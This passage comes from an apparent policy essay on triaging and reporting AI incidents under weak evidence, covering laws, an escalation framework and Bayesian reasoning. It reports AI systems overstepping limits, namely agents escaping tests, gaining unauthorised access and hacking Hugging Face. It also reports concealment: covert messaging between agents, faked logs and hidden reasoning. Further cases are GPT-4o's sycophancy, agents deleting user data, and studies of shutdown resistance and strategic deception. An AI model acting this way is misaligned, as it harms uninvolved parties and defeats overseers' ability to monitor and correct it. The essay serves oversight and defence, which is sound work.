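| EU drug safety | Whether the drug caused the reaction | The patient, the reporter, the drug and the reaction |
| EU medical devices | Whether the incident is reportable | Enough to suspect that it might be |
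| EU AI Act | Whether the system caused the harm, if a link is reasonably likely | That serious harm occurred |
| EU Code of Practice | Whether the model caused the event, if a link is reasonably likely | That serious harm or a serious breach occurred |
| California's SB 53 | No provision for doubt | That the incident meets one of four definitions |
| New York's RAISE Act | Whether the incident occurred, if a belief that it did is reasonable | Facts that support this belief |

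A low standard of proof doesn't help if the developer notices the event late. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Any deadline that ran from discovery would have started about two months after the event.

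### Ten incidents and eight criteria

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined how much such conditions matter by applying a set of criteria to ten documented incidents. They used the framework proposed in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, which sorts incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that call for sharing information or offering support ("alert") and those that need no international response ("discard").

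An analyst works through eight criteria in order. An incident must first pass the test of AI causation described earlier. The second criterion excludes certain areas, such as military use. The third lists triggers for immediate escalation, including stolen model weights, loss of control, and help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The analyst then checks whether the incident belongs to a pattern with a shared root cause, how severe the harm is, whether containing it requires several countries, and whether irreversible harm in one country affects others. The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness in other systems or countries.

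| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Thousands of users made non-consensual sexualised images with Grok | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI | Escalate |
| A network of websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
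| Researchers found an exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Police disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| A military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later attacked a school | Discard |

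The framework's opening gate can discard a report because the cause is uncertain, as happened in the ricin case. Help with a biological or chemical weapon triggers immediate escalation, but only after an analyst accepts that AI was a cause. Nobody had confirmed that in this case, and the accused already knew some toxicology.

Discarding a case because AI's role is unconfirmed amounts to multiplying its harm by zero, a harsher discount than any in the scoring schemes described earlier. Suppose a plot could cause a harm of 10,000 and there is a 20% chance that an AI system provided essential help. The expected harm involving AI is 2,000, which is 40 times that of report B.

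There is a case for the gate because, without some test of AI's involvement, every serious crime could enter the queue. The framework decides only on an international AI response, and the Indian police had already disrupted the plot. But the test needs an "unresolved" option as well as yes and no. Gomez and colleagues allow for levels of confidence in the causal judgement, so an analyst could mark AI's role as unresolved, request the suspects' chat records and set a date for a decision. They also left the perpetrator's intent out of the framework, partly because analysts can rarely determine it during triage, and AI's causal role can be just as hard to determine then.

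The coding agent case passed the gate although nobody had identified the agent's operator or model. An analyst could be confident that some AI system was involved without knowing which one. A gate that required full attribution would have discarded this case too.

### Where proof of harm causes incidents to be missed

Gomez and colleagues identify four features of current rules that lead to under-detection. The most relevant to weak evidence is a requirement for confirmed harm. A developer may see that someone has stolen its model's weights but have no way of seeing the harm the thief does with them on other people's computers. If the developer has to wait for news of an injury, it will report the theft after the best chance to intervene has passed. The example is even stronger than Gomez and colleagues suggest, because SB 53's definition for incident reports requires death or bodily injury.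 The version they quote, which also counts property damage, comes from the law's protections for whistleblowers.

One proposal is to escalate before harm occurs when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable if nobody acts, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm. The second condition is demanding. Report B, which has a 5% chance of being genuine, would not meet it unless the team first assumed that the screenshot was real. Like the WHO's list of diseases, the proposal does not require proof of harm for events that are dangerous in themselves, but it still requires good evidence that such an event took place.

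Rules also assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, while the whole set reached 4 or 5. European rules already require financial companies to combine related computer incidents with the same root cause.

Combining reports can also improve the evidence. Suppose an unconnected user sends a screenshot similar to B, and such a report is twice as likely to arrive if the agent really evades its limits than if it doesn't. The probability of evasion rises from 5% to 9.5%, above the 6% needed for a full response. Three further reports of this kind would raise it to 46%. The team would miss this if it discounted each report separately. If all the users had copied the same picture, however, the extra reports would add almost no evidence.

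The other two features concern how rules define harm. Some thresholds are hard to test, such as the AI Act's reference to infringing obligations that protect fundamental rights. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are clear but leave out moderately severe incidents. Finally, most rules are written for events with a beginning and an end, but some harms are continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show signs associated with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule triggered by any such signs would always be in effect, so Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting abnormal changes in how often they appear.

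The test is limited evidence. It covered only ten incidents, the researchers were testing their own framework, and other assessors might make different judgements. Some results also depended on generous scoring. Under a strict reading of the severity scale, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category, although both reached level 3 in several. Most importantly, nearly all the incidents were prominent enough to attract wide attention, so the test can show how a rule misses important cases but not how many false alarms it would raise among thousands of ordinary reports.

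### An incident below California's threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a lawmaker asked whether the state had received any reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, replied that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" and said that the recent incidents at several AI companies had come to light through voluntary disclosure.

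Snow didn't go through the four definitions one by one, but the text of the law makes the result unsurprising. Nobody reported a death, an injury or $1 billion in damage, which leaves only the definition that covers deception. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, independent investigators found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This resembles the deception that the law describes, but it happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. One could argue that the exception for evaluations "designed to elicit" the deception of monitors should not apply to a test of hacking ability. Even then, the developer would have to conclude that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

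By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had disclosed the intrusion and Hugging Face had confirmed it, so the evidence was not weak. The harm condition kept the incident below the threshold, and better proof of what happened would not have changed that. Lowering the standard of proof alone, as New York has done, might not have made it reportable either.

The Office of Emergency Services defended the law to Mission Local, saying it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a reasonable aim, since an office that received every minor intrusion would have trouble finding the serious ones. But this case was serious. Snow described the recent intrusions as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously compromising the live systems of uninvolved businesses. He added that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour in the weeks before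 but had not fixed it in time. A duty to report near misses might have brought that behaviour to the state's attention before the hack, though nobody can tell whether the state would have acted on it.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required reports of certain events that increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request, even if the harm had not yet occurred.

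Requiring proof of harm before companies must report is circular. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may lock in bad policies and acting too late may leave society exposed. The law therefore aims to generate evidence for later decisions. If companies must report only after catastrophic harm or a demonstrated increase in catastrophic risk, the state receives little of the early evidence it needs to recognise such risks.

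### Proposed changes

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But it also finds gaps in Europe, where the rules require neither an independent external investigation nor routine sharing of lessons between developers. The brief makes seven recommendations:

- Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
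- Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Require more reliable ways to attribute actions to particular agents.
- Specify which data developers must preserve.
- Test "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
- Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out and share the lessons.

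The first two would address the reasons the Hugging Face incident fell outside California's law. Better attribution and preserved data would reduce doubt, so fewer reports would need a rule for uncertain cases. A safe harbour would make candour less risky. Hoefer points out that a detailed incident report can help engineers prevent the next failure, but it can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when.

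The seven include no rule for cases of doubt like the one for medical devices. Such a rule would matter most for near misses, because an event that caused no harm often leaves less evidence. Without it, a developer could avoid reporting a suspected near miss by leaving the suspicion unresolved.

California may change its AI rules soon. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. On 2 December, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that Newsom planned an executive order to help agencies put new AI regulations into effect faster.

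### Does a duty to report imply high priority?

A rule that requires reports of doubtful cases sets a low standard of proof mainly because reporting takes little effort, so the rule is weak evidence that doubt deserves urgent attention. For example, telling an authority about B might take 1 unit of staff time and, if B is real, let other operators avert 100 units of harm.

| Action on report B | Cost | Harm averted if real | Worthwhile above |
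|---|---|---|---|
| Report it to an authority | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Pause the agent for an hour | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| Respond fully | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |

At 5%, the team should notify the authority and pause the agent but not respond fully. If its estimate fell to 1.5%, the report would no longer justify a pause, but the team should still notify the authority. A team can therefore have a legal duty to report an incident and still give any larger response a low priority.

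Precautionary rules are also little help in ordering a queue. They determine whether a threat justifies action, and if 30 reports meet a rule's harm and knowledge conditions, the rule applies equally to all of them. The team still needs to compare how much harm each response would prevent and how much work it would take.

A lower standard of proof increases the number of reports, so ranking them becomes more important for the authority that receives them. Suppose there are 1,000 possible incidents in a year. One hundred have a 60% chance of being real, and the other 900 have a 5% chance. If companies must report only incidents that are more likely real than not, the authority receives 100 reports, of which about 60 are real. If companies must also report the doubtful cases, it receives 1,000 reports, of which about 105 are real.

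If the authority has enough staff to check every report at a cost of 5 units each, it spends an extra 4,500 units to find 45 more real incidents, or 100 units per incident. That is worthwhile if early action on an incident averts a harm of 1,000 units, but not if it averts only 20. With staff for only 100 checks, the authority would find about 60 real incidents if it started with the most probable reports, but only 10 or 11 if it treated all 1,000 as equally urgent and chose at random. A broad duty to report could therefore work worse than a narrow one if the authority doesn't rank the reports.

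A doubtful report should sometimes come before a more probable one, because the alleged harm may be much greater. Drug regulators handle this by setting deadlines according to severity. In the United States, companies must report a drug reaction within 15 days if it is both serious and unexpected, meaning that the drug's label doesn't already list it. Other reactions can usually wait for a periodic report. The 15-day deadline still applies if a doctor is unsure whether the drug caused the reaction.

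The "unexpected" criterion and the WHO's question about unusual events both give priority to novelty. In novel cases, existing warnings and controls may not protect people, and others can learn the most from an early report. That is a stronger reason for priority than weak evidence alone. A blurry screenshot of a familiar fault is also uncertain, but confirming it would teach the team little. Gomez and colleagues considered novelty as a separate criterion but left it out because it was not sufficient by itself. They expect the checks for past patterns and near misses to capture what matters about novelty. A team could instead follow the drug rule and consider novelty together with severity, so that a harmless oddity would not get priority.

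If report B might trigger a 72-hour reporting duty, someone has to review it soon enough to decide whether the duty applies. The reviewer needs to establish which agent the screenshot shows, whether the developer was running a test, and whether the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. This may take an hour, so the report should go to the front of the queue for this initial review. Its priority for a full investigation can depend on what the reviewer finds.

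## Why early evidence of misalignment is weak

In a misalignment failure, an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not intend, without an attacker telling it to. The first report of a new misalignment failure usually comes with poor evidence, whether or not the report is true. If report B, the unverified screenshot, describes such a failure, an hour's review may therefore settle little.

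### What a first report lacks

A new kind of failure has no earlier cases, so investigators have no average from similar incidents to correct their estimate, and no monitor designed to catch the behaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe.

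Early signs of misalignment also tend to have ordinary explanations. The model may have misread an instruction, or the user may have asked for the behaviour in an earlier message that the screenshot leaves out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the possible causes into three groups: the system (its training, standing instructions and surrounding software), the context (the task, tools and information) and errors in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. A single incident can involve all three. Even the developer may be unsure of the cause. When an update made an OpenAI model flatter users in April 2025, the company could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the problem. Anthropic had full logs of three of its incidents, but it first described them as closer to operational failures and took about six weeks to conclude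 that they involved misalignment.

The behaviour may not recur when investigators look for it. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions. To reconstruct an incident, an investigator needs the exact version of the model, its settings and the state of its tools at the time. If an agent misbehaves in 2% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 50 reruns will show no misbehaviour. Fifty clean reruns would therefore lower report B's probability only from 5% to about 1.9%. Reruns can also make an incident look worse. One of Anthropic's models abandoned its attack when it identified the target as real, but in most reruns it carried on.

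Logs would help with all of this, but the developer usually holds them and may not keep them long. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reports that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some business customers had agreements under which it stored nothing. The longer period is meant for misuse, so if a model misbehaves while its user follows the rules, the logs may be gone after a month. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip to the Philadelphia police. If a customer's agent had sent it, a 30-day log would have been deleted before anyone looked.

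Finally, the system may hide what it did. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators some of their best evidence. But researchers have found that penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating instead of stopping. Not every misaligned system conceals its actions, though, and Anthropic found no attempt to do so in its four incidents.

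### Grading the laboratory evidence

Experiments can fill some of these gaps, because researchers control the prompt and keep every log. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Three of them rated each study on three kinds of validity:

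- Construct validity: does the test measure the property it is meant to measure?
- Content validity: does it cover all the important aspects of that property?
- External validity: would the results carry over to real use?

Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". Two or more "reasonable" ratings made it "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study had found evidence against the property. All other evidence was "weakly" plausible or implausible. Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies of each property and checked how stricter or more lenient ratings would change the verdict.

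| Property | Verdict | Stricter raters | More lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting autonomously towards goals | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Learning a different goal from the intended one | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuading people | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
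| Exploiting flaws in how it is rewarded | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting shutdown | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Knowing about itself and its situation | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments in all. Seven received a "reasonable" rating for construct validity, one for content validity and none for external validity. Many of the experiments used artificial scenarios or prompted the model towards the behaviour, so they can't show how often it would arise in ordinary use.

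Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This is a rating of the evidence, not an estimate of how likely loss of control is. A danger with a 1% chance and one with a 60% chance could both receive this rating if the studies of them had similar flaws. A triage team would therefore be wrong to convert "weakly plausible" into a low probability and multiply a severity score by it.

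The grades depend on judgement. All three raters agreed on 60% of the ratings, and two of the three agreed on nearly all the rest. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.24, partly because 79% of the individual ratings were "proceed with caution" and raters would often have agreed by chance. A measure designed for such lopsided ratings gave 0.67. But with so many ratings the same, the scale does little to separate better studies from worse ones.

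The verdicts are also about models available by mid-2025, which are now well behind the frontier. Since then, agents have broken out of test environments and acted on real systems, which is the kind of realistic evidence the laboratory studies lacked.

### One standard of evidence for every risk

Uuk and colleagues argue that regulators should not require the same strength of evidence for every kind of risk. Researchers can test whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice by asking it medical questions, but they can't responsibly release a model onto the internet to see whether it copies itself and escapes deletion. For the most dangerous properties, "proceed with caution" may be the best rating for external validity that a responsible study can receive, even if the danger is real. If regulators waited for a "reasonable" rating on every risk, they would act on dangerous medical advice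 but never on models that copy themselves.

However, the limit on feasible evidence only removes a reason to dismiss the risk. It gives no reason to think the risk more likely, because studies of self-copying would be just as limited if no model could copy itself. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, and even those studies supported only a weak verdict.

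They also warn regulators against diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence. The two pieces of advice are compatible if regulators respond to weak evidence mainly by looking for better evidence, which takes far fewer resources than acting as if the danger were proven. Uuk and colleagues recommend more realistic tests, monitoring after release and independent evaluators. Some of this work would also help against misuse, since criminals could use a model that can persuade people or copy itself. A triage team could set aside a fixed share of its time for investigating reports like B, so that this work never takes time from the response to a confirmed incident.

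### Searching public posts for scheming

Unlike experiments, reports from ordinary use describe behaviour in a real setting, but nobody controlled what caused it. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected such reports for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They searched the social network X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that appeared to show scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and that included an image or a link to a shared conversation.

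| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed screening by a fast, cheap language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Distinct incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

To score 5, a post had to include a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, and a scheming-related explanation had to be more plausible than an ordinary one. Of the 698 incidents, 516 only just qualified with a score of 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Many involved disobedience without concealment, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues count as related to scheming but not as scheming. They also acknowledge that limited AI ability may explain several of the most harmful cases, such as those in which agents destroyed databases.

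The amount of evidence can easily mislead, as the merging of duplicate posts shows. One agent's deletion of a user's emails accounted for 112 posts, which would have looked like many incidents if the researchers had counted each post. But their software also merged six separate cases in which the AI model Claude had deleted different users' data, and they had to separate these by hand. A triage team that merged separate cases in this way would overlook a recurring fault.

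The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed screening rose only 1.7-fold. More capable agents, wider use of agents or better reporting could each explain the difference. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many conversations had no incident, so the data can't show whether an average agent became more likely to misbehave.

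### Opposite rules for doubtful cases

Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave their two language models opposite instructions for handling uncertainty. They told the screening model, "When in doubt, rate it higher." They told the stronger model, which did the scoring, to "choose the lower one" when uncertain between two scores and to treat a doubtful case as an ordinary error.

Both instructions make sense because mistakes have different consequences at each stage. If the screening model keeps an irrelevant post, the stronger model has to read one more post, but if it discards a genuine one, nobody will see that post again. Genuine cases are still a tiny minority after screening, so a lenient scorer would fill the final list with false alarms.

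Suppose that 1,000 of the original posts showed genuine incidents and that 950 of these passed screening, along with about 182,500 others.

| Scoring rule | Genuine posts kept | Other posts kept | Share of the list that is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: keeps 95% of genuine posts and 1% of others | about 900 | about 1,825 | 33% |
| Strict: keeps 70% of genuine posts and 0.1% of others | 665 | about 180 | 79% |

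The strict rule misses about 240 more genuine posts, but most of the posts it keeps are genuine. This makes it a good choice for researchers who want to track trends or publish examples.

The strict score's trade-off would be a bad one for a team deciding what to investigate. Report B would probably score 3 or 4, because an ordinary explanation is at least as plausible as evasion, so it would not reach the list. A score of 5 roughly requires scheming-related behaviour to be more likely than not, whereas investigating B is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.5%. The strict score can also exclude reports from people who can't supply better evidence. Under the prompt, a post without a transcript scores 0, but many professional users can't publish one because their work is confidential.

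The prompt does call for separate ratings of harm and novelty. A triage team could use these to find and quickly check low-scoring posts that allege something severe or unfamiliar. However, harm and evidence aren't fully separated, because a post can get the highest evidence scores only if the behaviour itself is serious.

To test the scoring, two experts and nine language models rated the same 52 posts. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70 on a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.77 against the experts' consensus. This doesn't mean it judged better than either expert, because a consensus of two people is steadier than one person's scores and so easier to match. Raters could also agree because a forged screenshot fooled them all. The test doesn't measure how many genuine posts the screening model discarded. Such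 losses matter most for a new kind of failure, which may not resemble anything the researchers thought to describe.

### Gaps in confirmed incidents

Important facts can be missing even when nobody doubts that an incident happened. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audits reports of 22 incidents in which agents exceeded, or tried to exceed, their permitted limits. Most of the reports came from the developers, and all were published by 26 September 2026.

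Nine of the 22 reports didn't make clear whether the agent could have completed its task within those limits. If it couldn't, the people who set the task contributed to the failure, but if the agent ignored a permitted route, the problem lies more in the agent. In the first case, people could prevent a repeat by removing impossible tasks or giving the agent a way to stop. In the one incident for which a developer published enough figures to compare, tasks that no model had ever solved were about 47 times as likely as other tasks to come up on an unauthorised message board that the agents had built.

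Readers of the same report can disagree about whether the task was possible. When a second person independently extracted the information from all 22 reports, the two readers agreed on this only 55% of the time (kappa = 0.33). In almost every disagreement, one had inferred an answer where the other had recorded "unknown". An analyst who fills such gaps with guesses may therefore make an incident look better understood than it is.

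Most of the reports also left out attempts that failed. Bouke separates the rate of escapes into two parts:

escape rate = rate of attempts × share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose agents escape in two of every 1,000 runs. They might try only twice and succeed both times, or they might try in 200 runs and fail in all but two. The record of successful escapes would be the same in both cases, but in the second, removing the barriers would increase escapes a hundredfold. People usually write an incident report because an attempt succeeded, so we can't tell from the reports which case is true. Bouke recommends that developers record blocked attempts, whether the task was possible, whether the agent had a way to stop, and whether it used it. Five of the 22 reports didn't mention stopping.

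### Is weak evidence a sign of concealment?

If a misaligned system hides its actions, the evidence against it will be weak. But weak evidence is a sign of a hidden failure only if such evidence is more likely when a system is hiding something than when it isn't.

*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), an essay on LessWrong, discusses Earl Warren's testimony to a congressional hearing in February 1942. Warren, then California's attorney general, said the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that sabotage was still to come. The US government later interned Japanese Americans. The lack of sabotage should have made Warren less suspicious. It was possible if saboteurs were waiting, but more likely if there were none.

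The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that a team has monitored for a month without finding clear evidence of a failure. Suppose the team began with these estimates:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of finding no clear evidence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 90% | 95% | 96.2% |
| Open failure | 8% | 20% | 1.8% |
| Concealed failure | 2% | 90% | 2.0% |

The total probability of a failure falls from 10% to 3.8%. The probability of a concealed failure hardly changes, so its share of the total risk rises from a fifth to more than half. The quiet month is therefore a reason to worry less overall, but to spend more of the remaining effort on checks that an agent would find hard to evade.

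Assumptions about the agent's skill make little difference here. Even if a concealed failure never left clear evidence, finding none would raise the odds of concealment relative to no failure by only about 5% (a factor of 1/0.95), because systems without a failure almost always show no clear evidence either.

Weak evidence can be alarming if an innocent system would rarely produce it. Suppose the team obtains the agent's logs for the hour shown in report B, and the logging system seldom fails. If the report is genuine, the agent may have deleted or altered some of the records.

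| What the logs contain | Chance if B is genuine | Chance if B is false | Probability that B is genuine afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear trace of evasion | 45% | 1% | 70% |
| An unexplained gap | 40% | 1% | 68% |
| A complete record with no trace | 15% | 98% | 0.8% |

Here the gap is 40 times as likely if the report is genuine as if it is not, and it is almost as incriminating as a clear trace. This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, determines how far the evidence should move the estimate. If the logging system were so unreliable that 40% of innocent runs had such a gap, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 5%. A team therefore needs to know how often its logs fail for ordinary reasons before it can treat a gap as suspicious. The inference from a developer's silence, discussed earlier, likewise depended on how often innocent developers release their logs.

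The argument becomes unfalsifiable when someone counts every result in its favour. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who described the logic of witch trials in 1631. A bad life counted as proof that a woman was a witch, and so did a good life, because witches supposedly pretended to be virtuous. Both fear in prison and the lack of it also counted as proof of guilt.

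Probability theory rules this out because the estimates after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is, must average to the original estimate. In the table, the three results have chances of about 3%, 3% and 94%, and the weighted average of the estimates after them is the original 5%. If finding a trace or a gap would raise the probability, finding a complete record with no trace has to lower it.

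A skilled agent could forge a complete record, and the 15% in the table allows for that. Someone could argue for a higher figure. But if evasive agents left a clean record 98% of the time, as innocent ones do, a clean record would neither raise nor lower the probability from 5%. Traces and gaps together would make up the remaining 2%, the same as for a false report, so learning that the logs contained one or the other wouldn't support the report either. The logs would then be useless as evidence, and the team would need a different source.

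A better solution is to keep a copy of the logs where the agent can't change them. If this cut the chance of a successful forgery from 15% to 1%, a clean record would lower the probability that B is genuine to about 0.05%. Secure logs therefore make it easier to rule out misalignment as well as to detect it.

Concealment does justify raising estimates of how often failures happen. Bouke points out that if a monitor only observes agents and doesn't stop them, concealment makes the recorded rates of attempts and escapes too low. A team could measure the effect by staging escapes and checking how many its monitor catches. If the monitor caught 12 of 20 staged escapes, a team that had recorded 30 real escapes would estimate that about 50 had happened. The true number could be higher if real agents hide better than the staged ones. This correction raises the estimate for the whole group of agents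 without treating each agent with no recorded incidents as suspect.

People can also guard against explaining away unwelcome results by deciding beforehand what those results would mean. In *How will we update about scheming?*, a 2025 post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated how much he expected future evidence to change his mind. He put the chance that the first AI systems capable of replacing top human experts would be scheming at about 25%. A triage team could do the same for report B by filling in the two middle columns of the table before anyone opens the logs.

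## Early warning signs in three AI incidents

OpenAI had evidence of a problem before two well-documented incidents but did not act on it in time. In a third incident, Anthropic noticed nothing for more than two months. This difference matters because a triage rule can raise or lower a signal's priority only after someone has noticed it.

In these cases, the alternative to lowering an uncertain report's priority is a precautionary rule. If a report might involve serious harm and nobody can yet explain it, the rule requires the team to investigate at once or take a temporary protective measure.

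### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what staff knew at each stage.

| Date | What OpenAI knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the update, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off | Approved the release |
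| 24–25 April | Nothing new | Released the update to users |
| 26–27 April | Early usage and feedback showed by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended | Changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday |
| 28 April | The fault was clear | Began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The testers had vague doubts but didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's review process also made it hard for such doubts to stop a release. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, while the company ran tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress.

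A confidence discount would have supported the decision to launch, because the testers had only an impression and couldn't name the fault. But the favourable metrics were weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its trials with users measure the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well in such a trial, so a good result couldn't rule out flattery. None of the automated tests for new releases measured sycophancy either.

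Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of updates make a model seriously sycophantic. If trial users like 95% of those updates and 80% of the others, their approval raises the probability of sycophancy from 10% to about 12%. If expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of the others, regardless of whether trial users like them, their unease raises the probability further, to about 28%. The testers' vague unease is more informative than the trial users' approval because it differs more between sycophantic updates and the others.

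Under the precautionary rule, OpenAI would have held the update back while it investigated why testers were uneasy. The company already had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. The rule would have delayed this update and any others that made testers uneasy. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so even delaying every one by a week would have added up to only five weeks. Holding this update back would have spared users up to five days with the faulty model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

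Whether this would be worthwhile depends on how often testers' doubts turn out to be unfounded, and OpenAI's account includes no figure for that. Delays also keep real improvements from users. The mistake was relatively easy to reverse because the company watched the release closely and still had the old version.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when trials with users go well, but it didn't specify how strong a signal has to be. Experts who spend enough time with a new model will probably always find something odd, so a company that stopped each time would release very little. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers test some updates before release. A vague doubt justifies such a test more easily than it justifies blocking a launch, because the test is less disruptive and may reveal what is wrong.

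### Messages between OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of their hacking ability. Related behaviour had begun two months earlier, while OpenAI was training models. The company had given agents access to an internal server that supplied software packages, and the agents started using it to send each other messages. The following timeline is based on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

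| Date | Event | What OpenAI's staff saw | How they ranked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file, and others later began leaving notes too | Nothing | Not seen |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed an agent using the messages, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
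| 27 June | Agents probed the research network | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were exchanging messages | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity made the server unavailable | Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | High: they took the server offline, revoked credentials and fixed known weaknesses |
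| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing | Not seen |
| 19 July | Agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alert | High: staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

A confidence discount would have made little difference to the priority of the 26 May and 27 June signals if the team had scored only what had already happened, because staff had direct evidence of the behaviour and knew that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. They didn't know why the agents were doing it or what the agents might do next. The team probably ranked the signals low because it judged behaviour that had caused no obvious harm to be less severe.

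The discount would have mattered if the team had scored what the behaviour could lead to. On a ten-point scale, unauthorised messages in a test environment might have a severity of 2 and a confidence factor of 1. An attack on another company might have a severity of 8 and a confidence factor of 0.2, because in June there was little evidence that one would follow. Multiplying severity by confidence gives scores of 2 and 1.6, so the possible attack would rank below the confirmed messages.

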